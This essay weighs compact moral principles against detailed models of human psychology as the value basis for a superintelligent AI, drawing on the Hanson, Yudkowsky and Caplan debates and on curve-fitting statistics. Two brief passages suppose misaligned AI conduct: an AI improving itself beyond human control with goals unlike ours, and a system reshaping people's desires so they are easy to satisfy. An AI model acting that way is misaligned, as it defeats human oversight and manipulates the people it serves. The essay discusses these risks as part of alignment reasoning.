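# Simple Moral Principles or a Detailed Model of Human Psychology as the Basis for a Superintelligent System's Values

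## The question and where it was first argued

An old question in the theory of safe artificial intelligence is what a system far more capable than people should base its values on. One proposal is to give it compact principles, a moral standard short enough to state in a few sentences. The rival proposal is to give it a detailed model of human psychology that would predict the many particular things people approve of, condemn and want, and ideally reproduce the mental processes that produce those judgments and desires.

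An everyday example shows the difference. Suppose a mother has saved enough to pay for a year of tutoring. Her son would gain a little from it, but two children across town would gain much more, and they and their parents want it just as much as her family does. She asks the system whether she may spend the money on her son.

Suppose the system works from one principle, "it is good for people to get what they want", and adds up the wants on each side. Her wish to see her son do well counts as only one more want in the sum. If the system gives everybody's wants the same weight, the total is larger for the two children across town, and with no other principle to apply, the system advises her to give the money away. The principle doesn't require equal weights, so the designers would have to settle that separately.

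A system with the detailed model would start from how people judge such cases. It would presumably predict that nearly everyone thinks she may pay for her own son's lessons, and that a fair number would think worse of her if she didn't. It would predict the opposite judgement of a mother who sits on a committee that gives out publicly funded tutoring and picks her son. The predicted judgement may shift again if the stakes for the other children are higher or the family lives in another culture, and no short sentence reproduces the whole pattern.

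So the two systems give the mother different advice. The common tolerance for favouring one's own child may be a mistake left over from human evolution, which a clearer mind would drop, or it may be evidence that the short principle leaves out something that matters.

### The terms of the dispute

People who worry about this question usually have a superintelligence in mind, meaning an AI system that far outperforms the best human minds at practically every intellectual task. The question would matter less if the system only gave advice. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm warned that an AI might improve itself past the point where people can control it, and that the result could be disastrous if its goals then differed from human goals. One remedy they considered was giving the AI human goals before that happens, but they argued that what people want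 is complex and hard to specify.

Value learning is one response to that problem. Designers have the AI infer its goal from evidence about people, such as their choices and stated judgements, instead of writing the goal out in full. This doesn't by itself settle the choice between compact principles and a detailed model, because a system could study a million human judgements and then summarise them all with one short rule.

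Much of that evidence consists of moral intuitions. A moral intuition is a judgement that something is right or wrong, good or bad, that a person has without deriving it from a principle. In a public debate with Hanson on the foundations of morality, the economist Bryan Caplan (2009) said it would be wrong for him to walk over to Hanson and punch him, which anyone can see without a theory. A moral principle is a general rule that yields verdicts on many cases at once. Caplan generalized from his example to the principle that it would probably be wrong to punch anyone in the room. He then allowed an exception, because the punch would be fine if Hanson had agreed to a boxing match.

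Caplan trusts intuitions about single cases more than general rules, and he revises a rule when it conflicts with a case. Hanson thought such intuitions were mostly unreliable and wanted to use rules to correct them.

### Hanson's post and Yudkowsky's reply

Hanson and Yudkowsky, the two main parties, knew each other's views well. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is a book of their arguments about how abruptly AI might overtake people. By then Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. They argued less about moral principles, and that disagreement began without any mention of AI.

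In late May 2009, Hanson asked in *Minimal Morality*, a short post on the blog Overcoming Bias, what moral beliefs people should hold if they expect very large errors in their moral intuitions. He answered that they should trust only the simplest consistent pattern in those intuitions, much as a statistician fits a simpler curve to noisier data. The pattern he found was that it is usually fine to do what you want, to get what you want, so long as no one else cares. He chose deliberately dull examples, such as picking up a dropped pencil, skipping a boring magazine article, or scratching an itch that no one will notice. From this pattern he moved to the economist's standard of efficiency, which roughly favours whatever outcome people would together pay most to have. He argued that the available intuitions are too poor to support an estimate of true morality much different from this standard,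 though he did not claim to be sure that the two match.

Caplan (2009) called this the least plausible moral principle since "might makes right". He objected that it depends entirely on the word "usually". People always act to get what they want, so a principle that approves of this in general doesn't help identify the cases where it isn't fine. Caplan thought that Hanson would have nothing to say even to Hitler beyond "I don't want that".

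Hanson's response changed what the principle was about. In a follow-up post Hanson explained that he had meant the goodness of outcomes and not the rightness of actions, and that he was setting aside the question of when it might be wrong to do good, or not wrong to leave good undone. Wants about other people's wants, including the wish to see them frustrated, go into the weighing like any others. In a comment under Caplan's post he put the idea almost mathematically. Let $u_i$ stand for how much person $i$ wants a given outcome. The goodness of the outcome is then

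$$G = f(u_1, u_2, \dots, u_n),$$

where $f$ increases in each $u_i$: if one person gets more of what they want and everyone else gets the same, the outcome is better.

That claim is clearer than the original slogan, but weaker. In the tutoring case, some children gain only if another loses, and knowing that $f$ increases in every $u_i$ isn't enough to rank those outcomes. Hanson needed a further argument, which he had given elsewhere, to get from this formula to economic efficiency. Even a complete ranking of outcomes would not answer the mother's question of whether she *may* favour her son, because Hanson had set aside questions of permission.

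Yudkowsky replied in *Nonparametric Ethics*, a post on the forum LessWrong that riceissa dates to 20 June 2009 in *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*. He argued that human values really are complex, and that error in people's judgements is not enough reason to replace them with a few simple principles. With enough judgements, one can use a nonparametric method, a statistical technique that assumes little about the overall shape of a pattern and lets the data determine its detail.

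Yudkowsky had long written that values are complex. In *Complexity of value*, a reference entry on the same site, he applies this to machines. He claims that if an AI has to act acceptably without looking at humans any further once it is built, its preferences must contain a large amount of data, and a small amount of data or code would not be enough.

### The challenge in the comments

The argument reached AI through a technical worry raised in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post. The nonparametric method in his example estimates an unknown value by averaging the known values nearest to it. A commenter asked what such a method could do far away from any data. Another answered that one should avoid extrapolating wherever possible and collect relevant data instead. That advice is hard to follow in the project then known on the forum as Friendly AI, the attempt to make sure that a self-improving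 AI turns out well for humanity. A superintelligence would face choices that no human has faced or judged, so it would have to extend human morality to cases where there are no data to collect.

Several people gave views on what this implies for AI. One suggested that the part of the AI that predicts moral judgements should be a working model of human brains, because a theory of what produces the judgements can cover cases that a record of past judgements cannot. Another thought the AI should not design a future society at all, but let people develop at their own pace. A third found the connection to AI far-fetched.

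In the sharpest exchange, which followed, the challenger was almost certainly Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent contributor (another participant calls him Wei), and the replies to him appear to be Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky conceded that "nonparametric extrapolation" sounded to him like a contradiction. He wanted to start from a detailed picture of human psychology instead of "Four Great Moral Principles", then apply other operations to it, such as asking what people would think of their own judgements after reflection, or what they would want if they knew what the AI knows. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had earlier proposed this extrapolation of values as the objective for a superintelligent system.

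Dai was not satisfied. Every process of extrapolation begins by gathering detailed data, he pointed out, so the richness of the starting point is no answer to Hanson. If Hanson is right that most of the detail in moral intuition is error, then the AI, being a good reasoner, should come to see this too. It should throw out most of its picture of human psychology and arrive at a few simple principles by itself. He asked Yudkowsky to choose among three positions:

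1. The AI will end up with a few simple moral principles on its own.
2. People might as well do the extrapolation themselves and program the results into the AI.
3. Hanson's argument is wrong, or doesn't apply to the kind of extrapolation an AI would do, and the AI's morality will be no less complex than human morality.

Yudkowsky firmly rejected the idea that people should work out the principles and program them in. Dai had expected this and said he listed the option only for completeness. Yudkowsky said he did not know in advance whether the AI would end with simple principles or its morality would stay complex. But he thought the AI should not discard its detailed psychology as "error", because most of the error under discussion would not affect an AI. He said it might well reject particular human conclusions after finding specific mistakes in them, but he regarded that as quite different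 from fitting a simple model or smoothing the data.

This answer is surprising from someone so committed to the complexity of value. If the AI could end with a few simple principles, it seems that somebody could have written them down at the beginning in a small amount of code. But the two positions may be compatible, because a morality could be simple for people to state and still be complex to program. "It is good for people to get what they want" is only ten words, and an English speaker understands it because they already know what a person is and what wanting is. A machine might need an enormous amount of data to apply the same words correctly. Dai didn't specify which kind of simplicity he meant in his first option, and Yudkowsky didn't ask him.

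His openness to a simple result is consistent with his earlier criticisms in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. There he criticised people who think that programmers need only install one great moral principle. He thought it an even worse failure to suppose that they needn't install anything, because any sufficiently advanced AI must discover the principle unaided. An AI that begins with a model of human psychology and works its way to something simple fits neither description, because it derives its principles from facts about humans. An AI that began from different facts might reach different principles.

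### Three questions in one dispute

The thread is hard to follow partly because the participants were arguing at once about what designers should put into the system, what the system should do with it, and what the result would be.

The two sides differ less than they seem to about what information the system needs. Even a system that follows Hanson's principle has to know what people want, and because wants are numerous and often hidden, it needs a great deal of information about human minds. The sides disagree mainly about how the system should use that information. In the tutoring case, a system with Hanson's principle uses information about the mother's psychology to find out how strongly she wants her son to do well. A system with the detailed model also considers everyone's views about whether mothers may act on such wants, and it treats those views as evidence about the moral standard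 itself.

Dai's challenge concerns what the system does with the evidence. It could treat people's judgements as unreliable measurements and look for the simplest pattern behind them. It might then replace people's approval of the mother who pays for lessons and their disapproval of the mother on the committee with one rule about satisfying wants. Or it could try to explain why people make each judgement. They may approve of the first mother because they believe children need someone who is partial to them, or only because they never pictured the two children across town. These explanations give very different reasons for keeping the judgement.

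Either procedure needs some account of what a moral error is. A reader of Hanson's original post objected that there can be no error rate without an objectively right answer to measure against. A commenter called Roko raised much the same point under Yudkowsky's post, and Hanson seems to have replied that the argument doesn't need moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. People who reject realism could take the target to be the shared "moral" part of what humans want. They could then still speak of moral error, but the target would itself be a fact about human psychology.

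The complexity of the AI's final morality would not fully settle the debate. If the AI ends up with a few simple principles, it doesn't follow that people should have programmed some in. Before the AI did its work, nobody could be confident which few were correct, and a wrong guess installed in a superintelligence might be impossible to undo. If the AI's morality stays as intricate as ours, Hanson could still have been right, because in May 2009 he was asking what human beings should believe when they have only their own unreliable intuitions to go on.

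## The case for simple principles from errors in moral intuition

Hanson fitted the whole argument of *Minimal Morality* into a few paragraphs. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People's moral intuitions about particular cases are clues to moral truth.
2. Those intuitions contain a lot of error.
3. The more error people expect in a set of data, the simpler the curve they should fit to it, and the same goes for fitting moral principles to intuitions.
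4. The simplest consistent pattern in the intuitions is that, all else equal, it is good for people to get what they want.
5. So people who expect very large errors should adopt something close to preference utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one that satisfies people's preferences most overall, or to economic efficiency.

Hanson's argument depends on moral intuitions being poor but not worthless evidence. If they were worthless, nobody could learn anything from a pattern in them, and if they were mostly accurate, a long list of principles that matched them closely would serve people better than a short one.

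Hanson picked wants because nearly every choice involves what somebody wants. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias shortly before the post appeared, he pointed out that "don't kill" applies to only a tiny fraction of situations, so people would need an enormous number of rules that specific. In the post, he argued that the familiar rules are mostly based on wants too. People defend the rule against lying by saying that lies usually hurt the victims more than they help the liar, and they set such rules aside when following them would keep many people from getting other things they want. Hanson admitted that wants don't account for every intuition exactly, but he thought people could lower their estimate of the error rate quite a lot before they would need a very different principle.

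### Principles as curves

Hanson worked out the comparison with curve-fitting in *Why Health Is Not Special*, a 2002 paper on medical ethics. A statistician tries to explain a scatter of points as the combined result of an underlying curve and an error process that moves points off it. In ethics, the points are intuitions about what is right in particular circumstances, and the curves are sets of principles. The error process describes how often intuitions are wrong, how badly, and whether mistakes about similar cases tend to occur together.

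A candidate answer combines a set of principles with an error process. Call the combination $M$, and call the intuitions $D$. Hanson ranks the candidates by

$$P(D \mid M) \times P(M).$$

The likelihood, $P(D \mid M)$, is the probability of getting exactly these intuitions if $M$ were true. The prior, $P(M)$, is how plausible $M$ was before anyone looked at the intuitions.

A small example with invented numbers shows why the expected error rate matters. Suppose people give ten verdicts about parents and children. A short rule, under which parents should do whatever satisfies the most wants, matches six of them. A longer rule with an exception for one's own child matches all ten. If each verdict has the same independent chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the verdicts favour the longer rule by a factor of

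$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^{10}}{(1-\varepsilon)^{6}\,\varepsilon^{4}} = \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{4}.$$

Suppose the short rule initially seemed twenty times as plausible as the longer one. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the verdicts favour the longer rule by 6,561 to 1, which outweighs the prior. At 40 per cent, they favour it by only about 5 to 1, so the short rule remains more plausible.

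The number of verdicts also matters. With a hundred verdicts in the same proportions, the odds would favour the longer rule by more than half a million to one even at a 40 per cent error rate, provided the errors were independent. Yudkowsky makes roughly this point about having enough data.

The result depends just as much on the short rule's starting advantage of twenty to one. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, took the comparison from Hanson and argued that it is more than an analogy, since intuitions are data and people should adjust their confidence in moral theories by the same rules they use in science. But he drew the more general lesson that the more error people expect, the more they should rely on their priors, which include background beliefs, hunches and whatever weight they give to simplicity. Someone who started out sure that people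 have rights which no sum of wants can override would rely on that conviction more after learning that intuitions about cases are unreliable. Large errors should therefore move people towards simple principles only if they already thought that simple principles were more likely to be true.

Hanson was more careful about this in 2002 than in his post, writing that heavy distrust of intuitions "might, but need not" lead people to very general principles such as utilitarianism. If only some intuitions look bad, people can rely on the rest and extend the pattern they find there to the cases where their intuitions are suspect.

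### Two signs of a mistaken intuition

That advice is useful only to someone who can tell which intuitions are suspect. Hanson reviewed what six philosophers, including John Rawls and Peter Singer, wrote about mistaken moral judgements and picked out two signs of error that he thought were widely accepted.

One reason to distrust a moral intuition is that it arose by historical accident. Every intuition has a cause, so having one can't count against it. Hanson asked whether the same intuition would have appeared if circumstances had been somewhat different. He expected most intelligent social creatures to evolve something like "Keep your promises", and he trusted that intuition more as a result. He also imagined people learning that an experimenter had given them their moral intuitions at random to see what they would do with odd ones. They would presumably then trust those intuitions less.

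The other sign is an unconscious bias towards oneself or one's own group. Hanson thought that biological and cultural competition would leave nearly every surviving intuition serving somebody's interests, so favouritism alone is weak evidence of error, and self-deception is stronger evidence. For example, slaveholders could sincerely feel that they ought to protect slaves from a freedom they believed the slaves couldn't manage, and this feeling served the slaveholders' own interests.

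Hanson's main example was medicine. Many people feel that it is wrong to deny the poor health care, and that health is unlike other goods. Hanson proposed that early humans nursed sick allies partly to show loyalty, and came to see neglect as immoral because that belief kept the practice going. If so, we would expect modern people to care a lot about providing treatment and fairly little about whether it works, just as people who give chocolates don't first ask how hungry the recipient is.

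He had evidence for this. In the RAND health-insurance experiment of the 1970s, researchers followed about five thousand Americans for three to five years, giving some of them basically free care and charging others almost full price. People with free care used about a third more of it. They ended up with more glasses and more filled teeth, but otherwise the researchers found no significant difference in health. Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, which ranged from 1 to 5 per cent at the hospitals patients could choose from. Of 474 patients, four said the figures had influenced their choice.

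In Hanson's account, nursing the sick was a good test of loyalty among our ancestors because illness happened to be rare and burdensome. Insurance has since spread the cost of care over small regular payments, which are a poor test of loyalty.

These findings support Hanson's claim about motives better than his claim about morality. People may well buy care for their relatives to look loyal, but it may still be wrong to refuse a poor patient a treatment that works. The RAND results also concern only the extra care that people use when it is free, so they don't measure how much good the rest does.

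In the discussion on Overcoming Bias, a commenter whom Hanson called Kevin asked why the two signs should seem right to Hanson. Kevin suspected that they rest on other intuitions, namely that moral truths are universal and that an impartial viewpoint is the best guide to them. In the paper, Hanson had conceded that these standards were open to question but applied them without defending them further. If Kevin is right, Hanson keeps some intuitions fixed to test the others, and the fixed ones already lean towards impartial principles such as efficiency.

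The common tolerance for a mother who favours her own son does fairly well by Hanson's standards. Most creatures that raise their young would probably evolve something like it, so its origin isn't much of an accident. The bias is also mostly conscious, since a mother who pays for her son's lessons knows she is doing it for him. Hanson observed that nepotism can feel morally required inside a family and look like corruption from outside. But to discredit this tolerance by his own test, he would have to show that people deceive themselves about it.

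### How much error there is

In *Minimal Morality* Hanson gave three reasons to expect a high error rate in moral intuitions. Intuitions depend on how someone frames a situation, they differ a lot between individuals in one culture, and they differ between cultures. He added that moral philosophers don't much trust the intuitions of people outside their field. He gave no figures for any of this. The argument needs them, because in the example of the ten verdicts the conclusion depended on whether the error rate was closer to 10 or to 40 per cent.

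Some of the variation may not be error. A commenter on the post suggested that moral truth might depend on the fine details of each situation, so people who answer differently when the description changes could be right both times. That defence works when the new description adds a relevant fact, but when two descriptions give the same facts in different words, at most one of two conflicting answers can be right.

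People may also disagree less than Hanson supposed. Experimental philosophy tests philosophers' thought experiments on ordinary people. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, reports that recent work in the field has tended to find that philosophers and lay people give fairly similar verdicts on most thought experiments, once the experimenters check that everyone has understood the story. He sees growing evidence that these are mostly the natural human verdicts, regardless of ethnicity or gender. He was writing about philosophy in general, so the pattern may be weaker for moral cases.

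Williamson didn't conclude that the shared verdicts are correct. People everywhere rely on the same mental shortcuts, and a shortcut that fails in some kind of case will fail for nearly everybody. Thinking harder may not help if it relies on the same shortcut. So agreement is evidence against noise, meaning error that varies independently from one judgement to the next, but the shared verdicts could still contain a great deal of systematic error.

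Beckstead thinks our moral intuitions contain a great deal of error, and his first evidence is historical. People in the past were confident but badly wrong about how to treat women, slaves, ethnic minorities, gay people, prisoners and animals. The best philosophers often did no better. Aristotle endorsed slavery, and Kant offered contorted justifications for atrocious opinions about women and children born out of wedlock. Beckstead infers that people today are probably making similar mistakes.

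Beckstead doubts that the old errors came from ignorance about the facts that people have since corrected. He cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that people tend to reach moral judgements through unconscious emotional processes and then make up reasons to give to others, so a person who loses one excuse can find another. People also don't always learn the facts available to them. For example, typical Americans believed that about 20 per cent of the federal budget went on foreign aid, when the true figure was under 1 per cent.

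The historical argument is persuasive, but it relies on moral intuition, which it is supposed to discredit. Beckstead can count the acceptance of slavery as an error only because he trusts the present-day conviction that slavery is wrong, which is about as strong and specific as moral intuitions get. The history is therefore a reason to distrust judgements that suit the powerful, but a much weaker reason to distrust detailed moral judgements in general.

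He also uses experiments on how people handle risk. People would pay about the same to insure against a danger of 1 in 100,000 as against one of 1 in 10 million, unless they considered both at once. In another study, they would pay only 20 per cent more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000, although the larger cut is worth about three times as much. These are mistakes about people's own interests, so they bear on ethics only if moral judgement uses similar shortcuts. That is plausible for decisions that involve large numbers or small probabilities, but less obvious for decisions such as whether to break a promise to a friend.

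Contradictions among moral convictions may be the best evidence of error, because this evidence doesn't depend on trusting any one conviction. Beckstead's examples include a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Start with a population of people who all have excellent lives. Adding some people with worse but still worthwhile lives, without making anyone else worse off, doesn't seem to make things worse. Evening out the two groups so that the average rises seems to make things better. Yet the result is a larger population in which everyone is worse off than the original people were, and many people feel sure that this is worse than the starting point. At least one of these judgements must be wrong. A principle that adds up satisfied wants avoids the contradiction by rejecting the last one, because the larger population has the larger total. The contradiction doesn't show how often moral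 judgements are wrong.

The kind of error people make matters as much as the amount. Beckstead illustrates this with two compasses. The needle of the first wanders up to 90 degrees to either side of north, equally often each way, so someone who watches it long enough can work out where north is. The needle of the second wanders around a single reading taken from the first, so watching it for longer only makes its owner more confident in the wrong direction.

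A commenter Hanson called Norman raised this problem under the post on Overcoming Bias. When Hanson told him that bias is a kind of error, Norman agreed but said that bias is a different problem from noise. He compared Hanson to an economist who knows that a standard estimation method will give biased results but uses it anyway because the source of the bias is unknown. Hanson replied that errors needn't be independent, and that when they are correlated, people should be even more wary of treating patterns in the data as real. But that warning also applies to his own pattern, because if nearly everyone's intuitions lean the same way, the simplest pattern in them will too.

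### Overfitting

If moral intuitions are unreliable, any single counterexample also does less damage to a moral theory. Suppose a process that is right 60 per cent of the time produces a verdict against the theory. On that evidence alone, we should be at most 40 per cent confident that the theory is true. Beckstead points out that this limit no longer holds if the theory fits many other judgements better than any rival does, just as a scientist wouldn't throw out a good curve because it missed five unreliable points.

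A critic could reply that every counterexample has endless variants, so the theory gets a whole range of cases wrong. Beckstead answers that the variants add almost no evidence if one faulty shortcut produces the verdict in all of them. He still thinks that some counterexamples are fatal. Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, implies that adding many people to a hell makes it better if they suffer slightly less than those already there. Nobody who liked the theory had this implication in mind, and almost everyone is sure that it is false.

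Williamson adds a reason to prefer simple theories that doesn't assume the truth is simple. With $n$ measurements of a quantity $y$ at different values of $x$, there is always a polynomial of degree $n-1$ or lower that goes exactly through every point:

$$y = a_1x^{n-1} + a_2x^{n-2} + \dots + a_{n-1}x + a_n.$$

Some of the measurements will be wrong, and the curve goes through those as well. It usually misses new measurements, so the scientist has to start again with a still more complicated curve, a problem called overfitting. Williamson worries most that when a curve is flexible enough to pass through every point, scientists can't use it to tell which points are bad. With a stiffer curve, the bad points lie visibly away from the curve, so people can find and examine them.

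He thinks philosophers do something similar when they let one verdict on one thought experiment refute a theory. If the verdict is mistaken, they may discard a true theory and never come back to it. But he doesn't claim that anyone can measure simplicity exactly. For example, a sine function has three adjustable numbers and a cubic equation has four, yet a scientist would find it bizarre to prefer the sine function without some reason to expect a wave.

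Hanson's own principle may be more flexible than it seems. Because he counts onlookers' disapproval as a want, he can accommodate nearly any case in which people condemn something by supposing that enough of them want strongly enough to stop it. If a village hates a harmless marriage, for example, that hatred counts against the marriage under the principle, so the villagers' verdict may not be a counterexample.

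Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, also warns against fitting theories too closely to verdicts, using an example from Kant. Kant held that people must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means, a rule that doesn't distinguish between men and women. He also accepted that husbands were superior to wives, which people around him took for granted. Someone could reconcile the two by adding a clause about husbands to the rule. Powers doesn't suggest that Kant reasoned this way, but thinks the clause would be a clear case of overfitting, because it is ad hoc and the amended rule would also justify unequal incomes and inequality in public life.

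In this example the short principle was right and the popular detail was wrong, as Hanson would expect. But Powers also hopes that any moral theory will forbid a doctor to kill a healthy patient whose organs could save five others. That popular verdict conflicts with a simple principle about satisfying wants, just as the views of Kant's neighbours conflicted with his principle. People can tell the harmful exception from the good one only because they already have an opinion about which verdict is correct. Powers admits that ethicists have nothing to check their answers against, whereas a forecaster who predicts clouds can look at the sky.

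For that reason Powers treats simplicity only as a tiebreaker between theories that do equally well otherwise, which gives it far less weight than Hanson needs. Powers suggests instead that ethicists should select the cases to which they fit their theories, favoring those that a simple recipe can generate, such as choices between harming one person and letting several die. They could give less weight to elaborate cases, like Frances Kamm's story in which a runaway trolley and a runaway tractor both threaten five people, and the trolley, when diverted, hits a person whose body stops the tractor.

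### Dropped pencils

Hanson built his pattern from cases that many people wouldn't call moral. A commenter he addressed as Josh objected under the post that picking up a pencil you want is a matter of prudence. Josh argued that the search for moral principles should start from simple moral cases, such as kicking babies for fun, and he doubted that the best explanation of those cases would be about getting people what they want. Hanson replied that he was talking about which outcomes are good. Josh answered that this wasn't his main worry and asked again about the pencil.

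One can defend Hanson by saying that an outcome may be very slightly better because somebody got her pencil back, even if nobody would praise her for it. But little follows from this. Hanson said that "millions of such examples" fit his pattern, but he chose examples in which nobody else cares what happens. In curve-fitting terms, he took all these points from one corner of the graph and then extended the line to cases where people's wants conflict.

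A commenter called Richard noticed that "people should get what they themselves want" also fits the pencil and the itch well, and that it leads to egoism. Hanson answered that Joe usually thinks it better for Joe to get what he wants, and also for Ann to get what she wants, if no one else cares. This counts against egoism, but it doesn't settle how much Ann's wants should weigh against Joe's, which the mother with the tutoring money needs to know.

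Another reader questioned Hanson's assumption that an outcome is better because someone wants it. Perhaps people want things because those things are good, as an itchy person might want to scratch because a scratched itch is better than an unscratched one. Hanson said he didn't see the relevance, but the distinction would matter a great deal for a system powerful enough to change what people want. If wanting something makes it good, the system could improve the world by giving everyone desires that are easy to satisfy. But if wants are only evidence of what is good, changing them would just make that evidence unreliable.

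### Concrete cases and simple rules

Caplan also corrects intuitions, but he does it with other intuitions, rejecting a plausible moral view when it conflicts with a more plausible one. For example, many people think employers should not be allowed to discriminate among workers, while almost everyone thinks workers should be allowed to discriminate among employers. Following the economist Steven Landsburg, Caplan finds the two cases very similar and the judgement about workers much stronger, so he rejects the judgement about employers.

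A reader objected that employers have bargaining power. Caplan answered with the example of a couple in which one partner can't bear to live without the other. The partner who could easily leave has far more power than most employers, yet almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to force that partner to stay.

Caplan's method has an advantage over Hanson's, because people can argue about a particular case without first agreeing on a theory of error. But Caplan ranks judgements by how plausible they seem, so the ranking doesn't show when self-interest has made a judgement seem more plausible than it should, as it did for slaveholders.

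Caplan's punch example remains a problem for Hanson, because most people are surer that it would be wrong for Caplan to walk over and hit Hanson than they are of any premise in Hanson's argument. When Caplan (2009) asked why Hanson was so humble about facts and so confident in his "One Moral Principle", Hanson replied in the comments that he wasn't very confident in it. He was less confident in most intuitions about cases, because they usually concern hypothetical scenarios far from the person's own experience. He said he might trust his intuitions about concrete situations he could find himself in.

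That reply does not apply to the example of the punch, since two debaters in the same room are about as concrete as a case can be. The remaining disagreement is about cases nobody has lived through. A superintelligence would have to decide many of those, and Hanson's distrust of intuition is most reasonable there. But his principle has no better record in such cases than intuition does.

Someone could accept these claims about error and still ask why simplicity should count in a moral theory. Beckstead notes that Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin are deeply sceptical of its value in moral philosophy, and he leaves the question open. In the discussion on Overcoming Bias, Kevin complained that Hanson judged theories only by how few intuitions they needed. He asked why it shouldn't matter how strongly people hold an intuition, how well it fits their other intuitions, or how much they would have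 to give up by dropping it. Hanson answered that the larger the errors are, the more people must favour simplicity to be accurate.

This answer doesn't address Kevin's other point, that some intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism are also abstract, simple and widely held. One is the "separateness of persons", roughly the thought that a gain to one person doesn't simply cancel a loss to another. A participant called Will, presumably the writer Will Wilkinson, whose conversation with Hanson had inspired the post, proposed the simple rule that people with evil desires shouldn't satisfy them. He found this more plausible than Hanson's rule about satisfying wants, though Hanson had told him that he didn't know of a stronger moral intuition than the one behind his own rule. Both rules are simple enough to keep even if moral intuitions have a high error rate, so the argument from error can't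 decide between them.

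## How much detail noisy moral judgements can support

Hanson's argument depends on the premise that the more error people expect in their intuitions, the simpler the principles they should fit to them. Yudkowsky accepted much of this, agreeing that a simple model can predict better than a complicated one even when the truth is complicated, because noise disturbs the simple model less. But he thought people already have enough moral judgements to support something richer than a few short sentences. Statistics can show when he would be right, and some large experiments on human judgement now give a rough idea of how many judgements a richer model needs.

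### Bias and variance

Suppose many research teams each collect a fresh sample of moral judgements and fit the same kind of model to it. Let $f(x)$ be the right answer for case $x$, and $\hat f(x)$ the answer that one team's model gives. Averaged over all the teams, the squared error is

$$E\big[(\hat f(x)-f(x))^2\big] = \big(E[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big).$$

The first term is the squared bias, which measures how far the teams' average answer is from the truth. The second is the variance, which measures how much the teams' answers differ because their samples differed. Teams using a one-line principle have little room to disagree, but they will all be wrong in the same way if the principle can't express the truth. A model with a separate setting for every circumstance can express nearly anything, so its bias is small, but its settings will partly reflect the accidents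 of one team's sample. This is the overfitting that Williamson warned about.

People don't seem to judge this balance reliably. Johnson, Jin and Keil (2014), in *Simplicity and Goodness-of-Fit in Explanation*, showed 75 people 16 scatterplots and asked them to pick the best curve for each, from a straight line (degree 1) to a quartic (degree 4). By the usual statistical criteria, the best curve was degree 2 for half the plots and degree 3 for the other half, so perfect choices would have averaged 2.5. The participants averaged 2.72, which is slightly too complex. But the paper also cites an earlier experiment with verbal explanations, in which 40 per cent of people preferred the simpler explanation even when it was ten times less likely. So if a moral theory seems too simple or too complicated, that is weak evidence that it is.

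### Neighbouring cases

Yudkowsky's alternative to a short formula was to use neighbours. Suppose someone wants to predict how people would judge the mother who spends her savings on her son's tutoring. With the method of k-nearest-neighbours, they find the $k$ most similar cases that people have already judged and average those judgements:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} y_i,$$

where $N_k(x)$ is the set of neighbours and $y_i$ is the judgement of case $i$. Nobody needs a formula for parental favouritism, only the assumption that similar cases usually have similar answers. If the errors are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$, averaging ten neighbours cuts the variance to $\sigma^2/10$. But the tenth neighbour might be a father who gives his son a public job, and people judge that quite differently, so every extra neighbour risks adding bias.

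A spline does much the same with a curve. The statistician joins short cubic pieces so smoothly that the joins don't show, and can penalise sharp bends to keep the curve from following every point closely.

Hanson's premise still holds for nonparametric methods. The noisier the judgements are, the more neighbours people should average, or the stiffer they should make the spline, and both changes remove fine detail. People using these methods don't have to assume in advance that morality fits into a few sentences, but they still have to simplify when the data are poor.

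Yudkowsky thought that equality before the law already works like this. If judges could tailor every decision to the individual, they would favour their friends and relatives too much, often without noticing, so a rule against favouring friends wouldn't fix the problem. A society therefore writes down its laws, which can be as complicated as necessary but are expected to treat neighbouring cases alike. He compared this to fitting a spline. The argument assumes that similar cases usually deserve similar answers and that judges are bad at adjusting for individuals. It doesn't require believing that ideal justice would treat everybody identically. A legal code with a special clause for every situation would resemble a prediction from a single nearest neighbour, with no smoothing.

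The analogy works well for favouritism because different judges favour different people. One is partial to his cousin and another to hers, so a common rule averages out their partiality. It works less well if all the judges are prejudiced against the same group, because the neighbouring cases contain the same mistake. The law can forbid judges to count group membership as a difference between cases, but that ban is a moral principle that someone has to supply beforehand.

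A commenter under Yudkowsky's post made a more general version of this objection. Most people think that "he was trying to kill me" makes a killing very different from an ordinary murder. Some societies have thought the same of "she was not a virgin on her wedding night". Averaging over neighbouring cases requires a distance measure that separates self-defence from murder but keeps the wedding-night killing close to murder. A flexible model could learn from people's judgements which differences they treat as important, but in a society that excuses the wedding-night killing, it would learn to excuse it too.

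### A worked example

Noise limits how much detail moral judgements can support, but more data can offset it. For illustration, suppose a compact principle has 2 adjustable parameters, a detailed model has 50, and researchers fit each to $n$ judgements with noise variance $\sigma^2$.

The variance depends on how many judgements are available for each parameter. If a model sorts the cases into $p$ equal groups and estimates one average for each, every group has $n/p$ judgements, so each average has a variance of $\sigma^2/(n/p) = p\sigma^2/n$. An ordinary least-squares fit with $p$ parameters has the same variance on average over the cases used to fit it. So

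$$\text{expected error} \approx \text{squared bias} + \frac{p\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Say that the principle misses some real moral detail, which gives it a squared bias of 0.04, and that the detailed model has no bias. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the expected errors are:

| Judgements | Principle | Detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 1,200 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 10,000 | 0.040 | 0.005 |

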